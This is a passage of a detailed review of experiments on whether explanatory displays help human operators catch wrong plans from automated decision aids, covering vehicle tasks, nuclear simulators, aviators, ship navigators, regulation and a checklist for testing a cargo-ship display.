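In the invented storm mission, the Recommender can leave the storm out of its calculation and propose the wrong vehicle. An operator who accepts the plan may not have read the bar graph, may have read it without noticing that the storm symbol was missing, or may have taken the graph's detail as a sign that the calculation was thorough.

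Several results suggest that people do not always read the added information. In one experiment covered in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, airline pilots assessing proposed landing sites for diverted aircraft verified the plans less when the display was more transparent. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people with the fuller display rejected fewer wrong plans when the software was more reliable. Tatasciore and colleagues mention unpublished data in which the fuller display helped people more if they were good at keeping their attention on relevant information.

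It can be sensible for operators to read explanations less when a system is reliable. If an operator spends 10 seconds checking each plan and 5 per cent of plans are wrong, finding each wrong plan takes an average of 200 seconds of checking, even if the checks never fail. Models of how people supervise machines predict that they will look most at the information they expect to be useful, and an explanation that nearly always confirms the plan soon stops seeming useful.

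However, people sometimes read the display carefully. In Gegoff and colleagues' 2025 experiment, students with advice on the screen correctly judged whether the displayed information was accurate in 93 per cent of missions. Since 35 per cent of missions contained an error and the students judged wrongly in only 7 per cent, they spotted at least 80 per cent of the errors when a question prompted them to look.

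The second explanation, that people overlook what is absent, is plausible but largely untested. If it is right, people should catch a wrong number more often than a missing symbol. The Recommender makes both kinds of error, but the reported correct-rejection rates combine them. In the 2025 experiment, some participants saw only the final scores, while others also saw the symbols and the amounts added or subtracted. The second group could have noticed an omission from a missing symbol, but was no better at judging whether the information was accurate, which hints that people do overlook what is absent.

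An operator can also read an explanation closely and neglect the evidence that contradicts it. In a nuclear control-room experiment in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, licensed operators detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked less system information when they had separate displays of what the automation was doing across the plant. The reviewers suggest that the displays drew attention away from the plant, and that watching both may have been too much. The tunnelling that Yeh found with cues would produce a similar result.

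The third explanation fits the pooled increases in trust and agreement, as well as the faster, poorer decisions that Wright and colleagues attributed to complacency. But people do not seem to need more trust to agree more. In the experiment that varied reliability, the fuller display raised the hit rate from 88 to 94 per cent without changing trust ratings. Pharmer and colleagues also describe a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens that found no significant correlation between how much individuals trusted automation and how much they depended on it. If detail makes a system look competent, people may act on that impression without reporting more trust.

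After noticing an error, an operator must still work out whether it makes the plan wrong. They may see that the storm is missing but not realize that the storm makes the other vehicle faster. A display could help people find errors without helping them with this harder step.

### Watching what operators read

Decision scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the Western Australian researchers recommend recording what people look at. An eye tracker records where someone looks, for how long and in what order. Alternatively, experimenters can cover each part of the display with a panel that the participant must open, and log which panels they open before deciding. The two eye-tracking studies in van de Merwe and colleagues' review used how long people looked to estimate their workload, but a workload estimate does not show whether they checked for a particular error.

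With the missing storm, the records might look like this:

| What the operator did | Likely record before accepting the wrong plan | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Did not read the graph | No look at the travel-time bar, or its panel stays closed | Fewer items, or a reason to check |
| Read the graph but not the map | Looks at the bar, but not at the storm | Put the storm and the bar together |
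| Looked at both and missed the omission | Looks at the storm and the bar | Mark the storm as "not included" |
| Noticed the omission but misjudged its effect | Looks back and forth several times | Show the result with the storm included |

The third and fourth records could be hard to tell apart, because a person can look at something without understanding it. Researchers could ask about the storm after the decision, though the question might make people check more carefully in later missions. Closed panels also take more effort to read than a normal display, so people may read less.

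To test directly whether people take detail as a sign of competence, which neither method does, researchers could add detail that is true but useless for judging the plan, such as how many calculations the software performed. If people then accepted more of both the right and the wrong plans, the appearance of thoroughness would probably be the cause.

### Telling operators how reliable the system is

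An operator who knows that a system often fails has more reason to check its plans. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* comes closest to testing this in the vehicle task. Its 193 participants used software that was either 65 or 90 per cent reliable. The researchers described the 65 per cent version as only reasonably reliable, with errors that might be "relatively common", and the 90 per cent version as highly reliable, with occasional errors. They didn't tell either group the percentage.

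When the display showed only the software's final scores, people had a much lower hit rate with the less reliable software. With the fuller display, the hit rate was about the same at both levels of reliability. The explanation therefore kept people from rejecting good advice just because the software had often been wrong before.

The fuller display gave no such protection against wrong plans. People using it refused 76 per cent of the wrong plans from the less reliable software and 65 per cent from the more reliable software. With final scores only, people refused 67 per cent of the more reliable software's wrong plans, so the added explanation made no real difference there. The drop from 76 to 65 per cent is somewhat uncertain, because the broader test of whether reliability mattered more with one display than the other was not significant, and because people using the more reliable software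 received at most 12 wrong plans each.

The experiment changed the description and the actual reliability together, so it does not isolate the effect of the description. A direct test would give everyone the same software and vary only what they were told about it. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands found a benefit from disclosing reliability, but in a different task. In 2024, Tatasciore and colleagues tested stating the software's confidence in each recommendation and found that it mostly raised or lowered people's willingness to agree.

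### Letting operators ask for detail

If people stop reading information that is always there, they might pay more attention to information they have asked for. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this idea in both 2025 experiments by giving participants the plainer display and letting them choose the fuller one for any mission. The fuller display appeared without delay and did not cover anything else, so asking for it had almost no drawback.

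| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 88 |
| When they could choose | After a preview, before the advice appeared | At any time during the mission |
| Missions with the fuller display | 39% | 43% |
| People who never chose it | 12 | 21 |
| People who always chose it | 4 | 12 |

Letting people choose the display did not improve d′ or correct rejections in either experiment, compared with either fixed display. In the first experiment, the hit rate was 91 per cent with the choice, 88 per cent with the plainer display and 92 per cent with the fuller one. People reported a higher workload when they could choose, perhaps because deciding whether to ask was an extra task. The second experiment, which measured workload after every mission, showed no such increase. The hit rate was again higher with the choice than with the plainer display, and so was trust.

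These null results are good evidence against a large benefit, but weaker evidence against a small one. The researchers had planned for an effect of *d* = 0.43, the average for a fuller display in their earlier work. If people see that display on only 41 per cent of missions and gain no more from it than usual, the expected effect shrinks to about 0.18. An experiment with 73 people would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. The idea was that people would gain more from detail they had asked for, but the results give no sign of that.

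People asked for detail mainly when the mission looked hard. In the first experiment, they rated the missions for which they chose the fuller display 5.54 out of 10 for difficulty, against 3.86 for the others. This is a reasonable way to limit effort, but it may let errors through. If the system fails to detect a fishing boat, the traffic looks simpler than it is, and an operator who asks for detail only in complicated traffic may not ask. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest showing people an estimate of each mission's difficulty to help them choose. On a ship, that estimate would have to come from something other than the list of detected vessels, because the list would omit the undetected boat.

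Tatasciore and colleagues describe another experiment, which compared detail on request with a display that made people step through every layer in order. People who could request detail did so on 68 per cent of trials. They decided faster and reported more trust than those who had to step through everything, with similar accuracy. Offering detail on request may therefore save time compared with compulsory reading, even if it does not help people catch errors.

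### Raising the stakes

People might check more carefully if mistakes had worse consequences for them. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) examined both risk and transparency in a similar vehicle task. Choosing the wrong vehicle reduced a participant's bonus, and by more on missions labelled high risk. Tatasciore and colleagues report that people checked the advice more and refused more of the wrong plans on those missions, which makes this one of the few remedies with a positive result for correct rejections.

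Tatasciore and colleagues used the same method in their first 2025 experiment but did not replicate the result. The mission window showed the risk level as "Low" in blue or "High" in red, and participants could earn up to 30 Australian dollars. Risk did not significantly affect hits, correct rejections, sensitivity (d′), response bias (c) or decision time. Participants chose the fuller display on 40 per cent of high-risk missions and 37 per cent of low-risk ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

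The researchers doubt that participants ignored the risk, because the same incentive had worked before. But the preview and the mixed displays may have weakened the effect of stakes, as they may have weakened the experiment's other effects. With one positive and one null result, the effect of stakes remains uncertain.

The incentive in these experiments penalised both accepting a wrong plan and rejecting a right one. Doubling both penalties leaves the best value of c unchanged, because the formula depends only on their ratio. Raising them in proportion therefore gives people a reason to check more carefully, but not to be more suspicious. Researchers could test whether people become more suspicious by deducting more money for a wrong acceptance than for a wrong rejection. This would also better match the cargo ship, where accepting a wrong plan is worse than rejecting a right one.

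### Giving operators more time

Time pressure makes people use automated advice less accurately. Tatasciore and colleagues cite earlier work in which a fuller display did not offset the harm from time pressure or from doing another task at the same time. A designer therefore can't use a better explanation to justify giving an operator less time or more vehicles to supervise.

Extra time alone might not solve the problem. In the experiment that varied reliability, participants had up to 60 seconds for each mission. They took an average of 13.5 seconds to decide correctly with the fuller display and 18.0 seconds with final scores only. Even so, people using the fuller display accepted about a third of the wrong plans from the more reliable software. They seem to have had time to check the plans but not to have used it. The averages cover only correct decisions, most of which were acceptances,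 so some people may have run short of time on the hardest missions.

More time will probably help operators who start checking a plan but run out of time, but it will do little for those who have already decided that the plan looks fine. A test could give people a short or long time limit and record whether and when they open the relevant panel. If most people who accept a wrong plan never open the panel under either limit, the designer should look for a remedy other than more time.

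### Withholding the recommendation

Operators cannot simply accept a recommendation if they are not shown one. In their 2025 experiment, Gegoff and colleagues expected the 142 students to read the displayed information more closely in the missions without advice, where they had to choose for themselves.

| | No recommendation | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Right vehicle chosen | 85% | 89% |
| Accuracy of the information judged correctly | 94% | 93% |
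| Time for a correct decision | 17.4 s | 16.1 s |
| Usability, out of 100 | 58.5 | 61.5 |

The second and fourth rows leave out the participants who saw no additional information. Without a recommendation, people judged the information slightly better but chose the right vehicle less often. The difference in judging the information was statistically significant but small, at one percentage point. People with recommendations also chose correctly more often than the software alone, which was right in 82.5 per cent of missions.

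With a recommendation, the additional information raised the share of right choices to 91 per cent. The benefit was not significantly larger with a recommendation than without one, so the experiment does not establish that explanations work only alongside recommendations. The result is evidence against the researchers' expectation that the information would help more without a recommendation.

The overall score also doesn't separate the missions where the advice would have been wrong from the rest. People without a recommendation may have done better on those missions, which made up 17.5 per cent of the total, and worse on the others. If so, withholding advice might still be worthwhile where a wrong plan would cause far more harm than a missed opportunity. On the cargo ship, however, hiding the plan would remove the operator's chance to stop it.

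### Asking for the operator's own answer first

Researchers can measure reliance by asking operators for their own answer before showing them the plan. This might also reduce wrong acceptances, because operators have to study the traffic before the plan can influence them. Testing this would require comparing people who answer first with people who see the plan from the start.

A rough calculation gives little reason to expect a large improvement from having operators answer before they see the advice. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people whose first answer was right kept it 80 per cent of the time when the advice was wrong. If operators are right on their own in 84 per cent of cases, as the students in the 2024 vehicle experiment were in practice, they would reject about 67 per cent of wrong plans (0.84 × 0.80). Students in that experiment who saw the advice from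 the start rejected 72 or 73 per cent. The figures come from different tasks, so they do not show that answering first would make things worse.

The calculation also shows that the procedure depends on operators being right by themselves. An operator who has not noticed the fishing boat will leave it out of their own answer. If the system makes the same mistake, their agreement may make both answers look right. Answering first would help more if the operator worked from a view the system had not already filtered, such as the unmarked radar picture.

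### Adapting the display to the operator

An adaptive display could show more detail when the operator seems too trusting and less when the operator seems overloaded. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built and tested such a display in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*. Participants searched 15 buildings in each simulated mission. A robot surveyed each building first and recommended light or heavy armour, and the participant then chose which to wear before entering.

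Half the buildings contained gunmen, and the robot was right 70 per cent of the time. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour. Meeting gunmen in light armour added a 20-second penalty. The average cost of each choice, for someone who knows only what the robot reports, is:

| Robot's report | Light armour | Heavy armour |
|---|---|---|
| No gunmen | 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 s | 7 s |
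| Gunmen | 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 23 = 17 s | 7 s |

Someone who always followed the robot would average 8 seconds a building, while someone who ignored it and always wore heavy armour would average 7. Someone who always knew the truth would average 5. Participants could therefore benefit from the robot only if they had some way to tell which of its reports were wrong.

Akash and colleagues recorded how 196 online participants behaved with each of three displays. The simplest gave only the report and the recommendation. The second added a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensors had detected. The third also showed seven thermal images from inside the building. The researchers then used the data to build a model in which a person's trust and workload are each either high or low.

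The software cannot observe trust or workload directly. After each decision, it updates the probability of each state from whether the person agreed with the robot and how long they took. It then picks the display with the best expected result, according to

total reward = *w* × decision reward + (1 − *w*) × speed reward

where *w* is the importance of a correct decision compared with a quick one. The researchers tried values of 0.50, 0.91 and 0.95. At 0.50, the software never used the thermal images because they slowed people down too much. At the higher values, it showed them when the person was very likely to be in the high-trust state.

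Another 197 participants tested the adaptive displays. People still made the best decisions with the fixed display that showed thermal images, followed by the fixed display with the sensor bar and then the plainest one. They were faster with the two simpler displays. The adaptive displays fell between the plainest display and the thermal-image display on both decisions and speed, and moved closer to the thermal-image display as *w* increased. With *w* at 0.91, people made better decisions than with the fixed sensor-bar display but took longer.

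Adapting the display therefore saved time but made decisions somewhat worse. That could be worthwhile when an operator has many quick decisions to make. If catching errors matters most and time allows, these results suggest that it is better to leave the images on the screen.

The estimate of trust is also crude, because it measures little more than whether the operator has agreed with the robot. In the model, a person with high trust agrees about 98 per cent of the time, and a person with low trust disagrees more than 99 per cent of the time. The estimate would not distinguish an operator who had carefully checked and accepted ten good plans from one who had accepted them without reading. The researchers also built the model from people whose display stayed the same throughout a mission, so it does not account for the effect of sudden changes to the display.

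The decision reward combined both kinds of error, so the experiment does not give a correct-rejection rate. But in most situations, the fullest display was the most likely to move people from high trust to low trust, which the researchers attribute to people avoiding faulty recommendations. Unlike the fuller display in the vehicle task, this display included evidence that participants could judge without relying on the robot's conclusion. For the cargo ship, the nearest equivalent would be a camera view or unfiltered radar picture of the water the ship is about to turn into, which might show the fishing boat even if the system had missed it.

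## Testing with trained operators and judging a display fit for use

In the experiments on refusing bad plans, most participants were students or online volunteers working on an invented task. The operator of the cargo ship would be a trained officer who also has to answer the radio, stands a long watch and rarely sees a wrong plan. These differences could make a display more or less useful. An officer might spot a bad turn without any explanation, or might be too busy to read one.

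### Licensed crews in a simulated nuclear plant

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operating crews in simulators of a whole nuclear power plant. In the first two, the displays showed what the automation controlling individual parts of the plant was doing. This automation included interlocks, which block unsafe actions; controllers, which regulate quantities such as temperature or pressure; and programs that switch groups of components on or off in a fixed order. Crews appeared to perform better when they could see this automation's activity.

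In the third experiment, the automation carried out operating procedures itself and separate displays showed what it was doing, but the benefit did not reappear. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore advise designers not to assume that what works for components will work for automation that acts as an agent.

One possible reason is that the two kinds of display help with different jobs. An operator who is running the plant and finds that a valve won't open needs to know which interlock is holding it shut. When software runs the procedure, the operator has to judge the software's work, and the display is one more thing to watch. But the third experiment changed both the kind of automation and the place where crews read about it, so either could be responsible. The cargo ship's planner is closer to the procedure automation than to an interlock, so the third result is more relevant to it.

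Following a recognised model is also not enough to show that a display is fit for use. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) reviewed the evidence for the SAT model and judged it too early to call the model validated. Performance sometimes, but not always, rose with each added level. Effects on workload were mostly weak, and one experiment with a robot following a path found no effect on situation awareness. Researchers had also put different content into the same level, so two displays that follow the model may have little in common.

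Other laboratory patterns have also failed to appear in realistic simulators. The "lumberjack" model predicts that more automation improves routine work but leaves people less aware and less able to cope when it fails. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed two experiments on automated procedures and found that neither matched the prediction. In the first, automation made routine work more efficient without measurably affecting awareness, workload or the handling of failures. They acknowledge, though, that most participants in that experiment were engineers, and that participants worked alone instead of in crews. Neither experiment tested the effect of showing operators more information, because both varied only how much the software did.

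Jamieson and Skraaning also note that only four of the 18 studies in an influential meta-analysis of automation used participants who were not students. The shortage of professional participants therefore affects automation research generally, and a designer has few other results to consult when a student experiment and a simulator trial disagree.

### Army aviators with four tasks at once

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,590 flight hours. In a desktop simulation, each aviator had to put out warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a drifting circle centred and balance the fuel in two tanks, all at once. Software that could do any of these tasks took over when a model of their combined demands indicated overload, and gave a task back when the demands fell. The researchers set the software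 to score about 80 per cent on three of the tasks and 85 per cent on the circle, roughly as well as a novice or slightly better.

Every aviator worked for ten minutes with each of four versions. With voluntary handover, a switch changed colour to suggest changing who did the task, and the aviator decided. With forced handover, the software took over the task or returned it without the aviator's approval. The transparent versions had an extra panel that showed the estimated workload and the thresholds for acting, and let the aviator adjust some of the software's rules. The opaque versions had only the switches.

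Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload, and that aviators did best without it as long as they controlled the handovers. They recommend that Army aircraft default to this arrangement, with explanations available on request. The averages in their report support only part of that conclusion. They had reversed some scores so that higher values always meant more workload or more trust, and the table below shows those scores in their original direction.

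| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Score for the warning lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Comprehension questions | 70% | 85% | 57% | 82% |
| Projection questions | 21% | 36% | 72% | 54% |
| Gaze time on the fuel task while automated | 18.0% | 12.4% | 33.3% | 13.6% |

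On these figures, aviators multitasked better and caught more warning lights with the panel. Those were the only statistically significant differences in the workload group, and the aviators' own workload ratings hardly differed. The text reverses the multitasking and warning-light results. It also says that aviators projected future events better without the panel, although the averages are much higher with it. Only the comprehension scores match the text. Either the table or the interpretation seems to contain a mistake, so the study is a poor basis for hiding the panel.

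The evidence on handovers is more consistent. Comprehension scores averaged about 84 per cent when handover was voluntary and 64 per cent when it was forced. Part of the gap may come from the questions. One asked which tasks the software had recently taken over, which would be easier to answer for an aviator who had approved each change. Aviators scored somewhat lower on perceiving the current state of the tasks when handover was voluntary.

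Vogl and colleagues also infer higher trust from the last row of the table, which shows that aviators looked less at the automated fuel task when they had chosen to hand it over. With automation this imperfect, looking away could equally be a sign of complacency. Ratings on the trust questionnaire did not differ significantly.

The panel described the software's estimate of the aviator's own workload and gave no objects or route to check. The researchers did not score whether aviators accepted good suggestions and refused bad ones. For the cargo ship, the study gives some reason to let the officer decide when to transfer control, but it does not show whether the officer would use a plan better with an explanation beside it.

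### Swedish navigators with manoeuvre suggestions

*Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation* (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes trials in which 19 Swedish participants steered ships in a full bridge simulator. These appear to be the same trials that Lighthouse reported. Seven participants were final-year students, and the others included officers, instructors and pilots. Each sailed three scenarios of about 25 minutes, some with and some without software from the marine technology company Wärtsilä. The software proposed a change of course or speed and could show on the chart how the manoeuvre would play out.

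Participants valued the preview most, because it showed how an encounter might develop and when they could return to their route. The preview assumed that every other ship would hold its course and speed. Participants saw that as a serious limit, since much of a navigator's skill lies in anticipating what other ships will do. They also called the software a "black box" and wanted to know how it arrived at its suggestions, but worried that more information could overload them.

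Participants' first impressions seem to have lasted. When an early suggestion differed from their own plan, they often dismissed the software and sometimes called it dangerous. When early suggestions matched their plans, they tolerated later differences more readily. An officer who has watched the cargo ship make several sensible turns might likewise be more willing to accept a turn they would not have chosen. A test that puts all its errors near the beginning would miss this effect.

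These findings come from group interviews, in which three participants who had sailed together could influence one another. Fifteen of the 19 participants already had a positive attitude to automated advice. Aylward and colleagues did not report how often people followed right or wrong suggestions, and the software agreed with the navigators most of the time. Like the experiment in which 34 navigators interpreted a system's plans, the study provides better evidence of what professionals understand and want than of the errors they catch.

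The navigators and aviators all worked for much less than a full watch, and the aviators had slept for an average of 7.6 hours and reported feeling alert at the start. The results therefore can't show whether an officer would still compare the rings with the radar in the sixth hour of a quiet night. Rare errors are also no easier to study with professionals, because they would have to judge just as many plans as non-professionals.

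### What the rules require

Rules for autonomous systems mostly describe what an operator must be able to understand and do. The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, calls for an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It also requires realistic testing, and further testing when the system changes. An operator could understand every symbol on such a display and still approve a wrong attack, and the directive sets no maximum rate for that mistake.

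Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that the law classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The article also lists automation bias as a danger they should be aware of. A separate article covers accuracy, but only that of the system's own output, so a developer could meet it without measuring how accurate the operator and the system are together.

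The Act excludes systems used solely for military purposes. As adopted in 2024, it also left cars, aircraft and marine equipment largely to their own sectors' rules, so Article 14 would probably not apply directly to the cargo ship's navigation system. The high-risk duties have not yet begun. Their new starting dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

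The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, has been drafting a code for autonomous ships. As of mid-2025, it planned to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026 and bring a mandatory one into force in 2032. During the drafting, member states agreed that a human master, on board or ashore, should be responsible for every such ship and have the means to intervene when necessary. This principle doesn't establish that the master will recognise a bad turn that calls for intervention.

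Skraaning and colleagues describe a draft standard from the engineering body IEEE that comes closer to a test. It set out measurable levels of transparency for users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and the public. An inspector could use these levels to check how much a system discloses. However, participants in Chan's study saw more with each fuller display but caught no more of the software's errors, so a high level of disclosure would not be enough to approve a display.

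### Whether explanations give false assurance

Requiring explanations might make an unsafe system easier to approve. The philosopher Wood (2024) makes this argument about weapons in *Explainable AI in the military domain*. The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross both consider explainability relevant to responsible use. Wood accepts that it helps engineers design a system and trace its faults, but doubts that it helps the people who use the system in combat.

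His argument starts from the problem that a short explanation leaves out many of the factors behind a decision, possibly including the one that is wrong, while a full explanation takes longer to read than combat allows. He cites an image classifier whose heat maps, meant to show which parts of a picture mattered, looked almost the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". An operator who had seen only the first map would have found it convincing.

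Wood's larger worry is that commanders may come to believe that anyone who reads the explanations critically can operate the system, or that training on one system is enough for another. They may then cut back the joint training through which an operator learns when a particular machine goes wrong. He compares this knowledge to that of an animal handler, who can predict a working animal's behaviour without being able to explain it.

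The argument is plausible, but Wood does not test it. The vehicle-task experiments support a small part of it, because fuller displays made people more willing to agree. No experiment described here examined whether explanations lead organisations to train people less.

The best reply starts from Wood's own concession that a person who approves each attack must understand the system and the situation well enough to judge the system's reliability and halt it. To halt a wrong attack, the operator has to know in time what the system is about to attack. Operators can learn from training where the system tends to fail, but not which target it has chosen in a particular attack.

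The developers of the Boeing 737 MAX deliberately designed one automatic flight-control function to work without drawing the pilots' attention. Skraaning and colleagues treat the accidents that followed as a failure of transparency. Pilots had to respond to the function's effects on the aircraft without clearly seeing what it was doing.

Wood's objections therefore apply more to reasons than to plans. Operators can read a drawn route or a marked target quickly, and it offers no justification for the system's choice. The evidence on reasons is mixed, so a display should include a reason only if it helps operators in a test. A reason can expose an error if it directs the operator to a particular message or patch of water, as in the first convoy experiment, but it adds to the false assurance if it only makes the system sound careful.

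### A checklist for accepting a display

None of these rules says how many wrong plans an operator may accept, so the ship's owner would have to set a limit before testing, based on the harm each error could cause. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent for plans that steer towards an undetected vessel. If 60 officers each receive one such plan and all of them refuse it, the display just passes. Had the true acceptance rate been 5 per cent, the chance of 60 refusals in a row would have been

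0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

or slightly under one in twenty. If one officer accepts the plan, the owner would need 93 officers to reach the same confidence.

The fuller displays in the vehicle task would fail this test badly, because participants accepted about a quarter to a third of the wrong plans. An owner who got a similar result would need another safeguard, such as an independent collision alarm, even if the officers liked the display.

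A trial for the cargo ship could use this checklist:

1. Check that the display is faithful before any officer sees it. Engineers can use the object-removal test on the trial's own scenarios, and should fix any display that leaves out a vessel that changes the plan.
2. Plant every type of error the system could make. These include a missed vessel, a wrong classification, outdated information and a poor choice based on correct information. Add harmless errors, and spread all of them through the session. Score each type separately, because officers might catch nearly every wrong classification and few of the missed vessels.
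3. Report how often officers reject right plans and how often they accept wrong ones, with the number of plans behind each figure. Compare both rates with those of officers who see the plan without the explanation. Good ratings for trust or workload should not make up for a failure on wrong plans.
4. Test the people who will do the job, after the training they will actually receive. Include junior officers, who may have less experience to set against a convincing display.
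5. Give them a realistic workload. They should have radio calls to answer and other ships to supervise if the job includes them, and some of the errors should come late in a full watch.
6. Repeat the trial after system updates. A new version of the planner may respond to different objects while the display stays the same. Even a real improvement is a reason to test the officers again, since people in the vehicle task refused fewer wrong plans when the software was more reliable.
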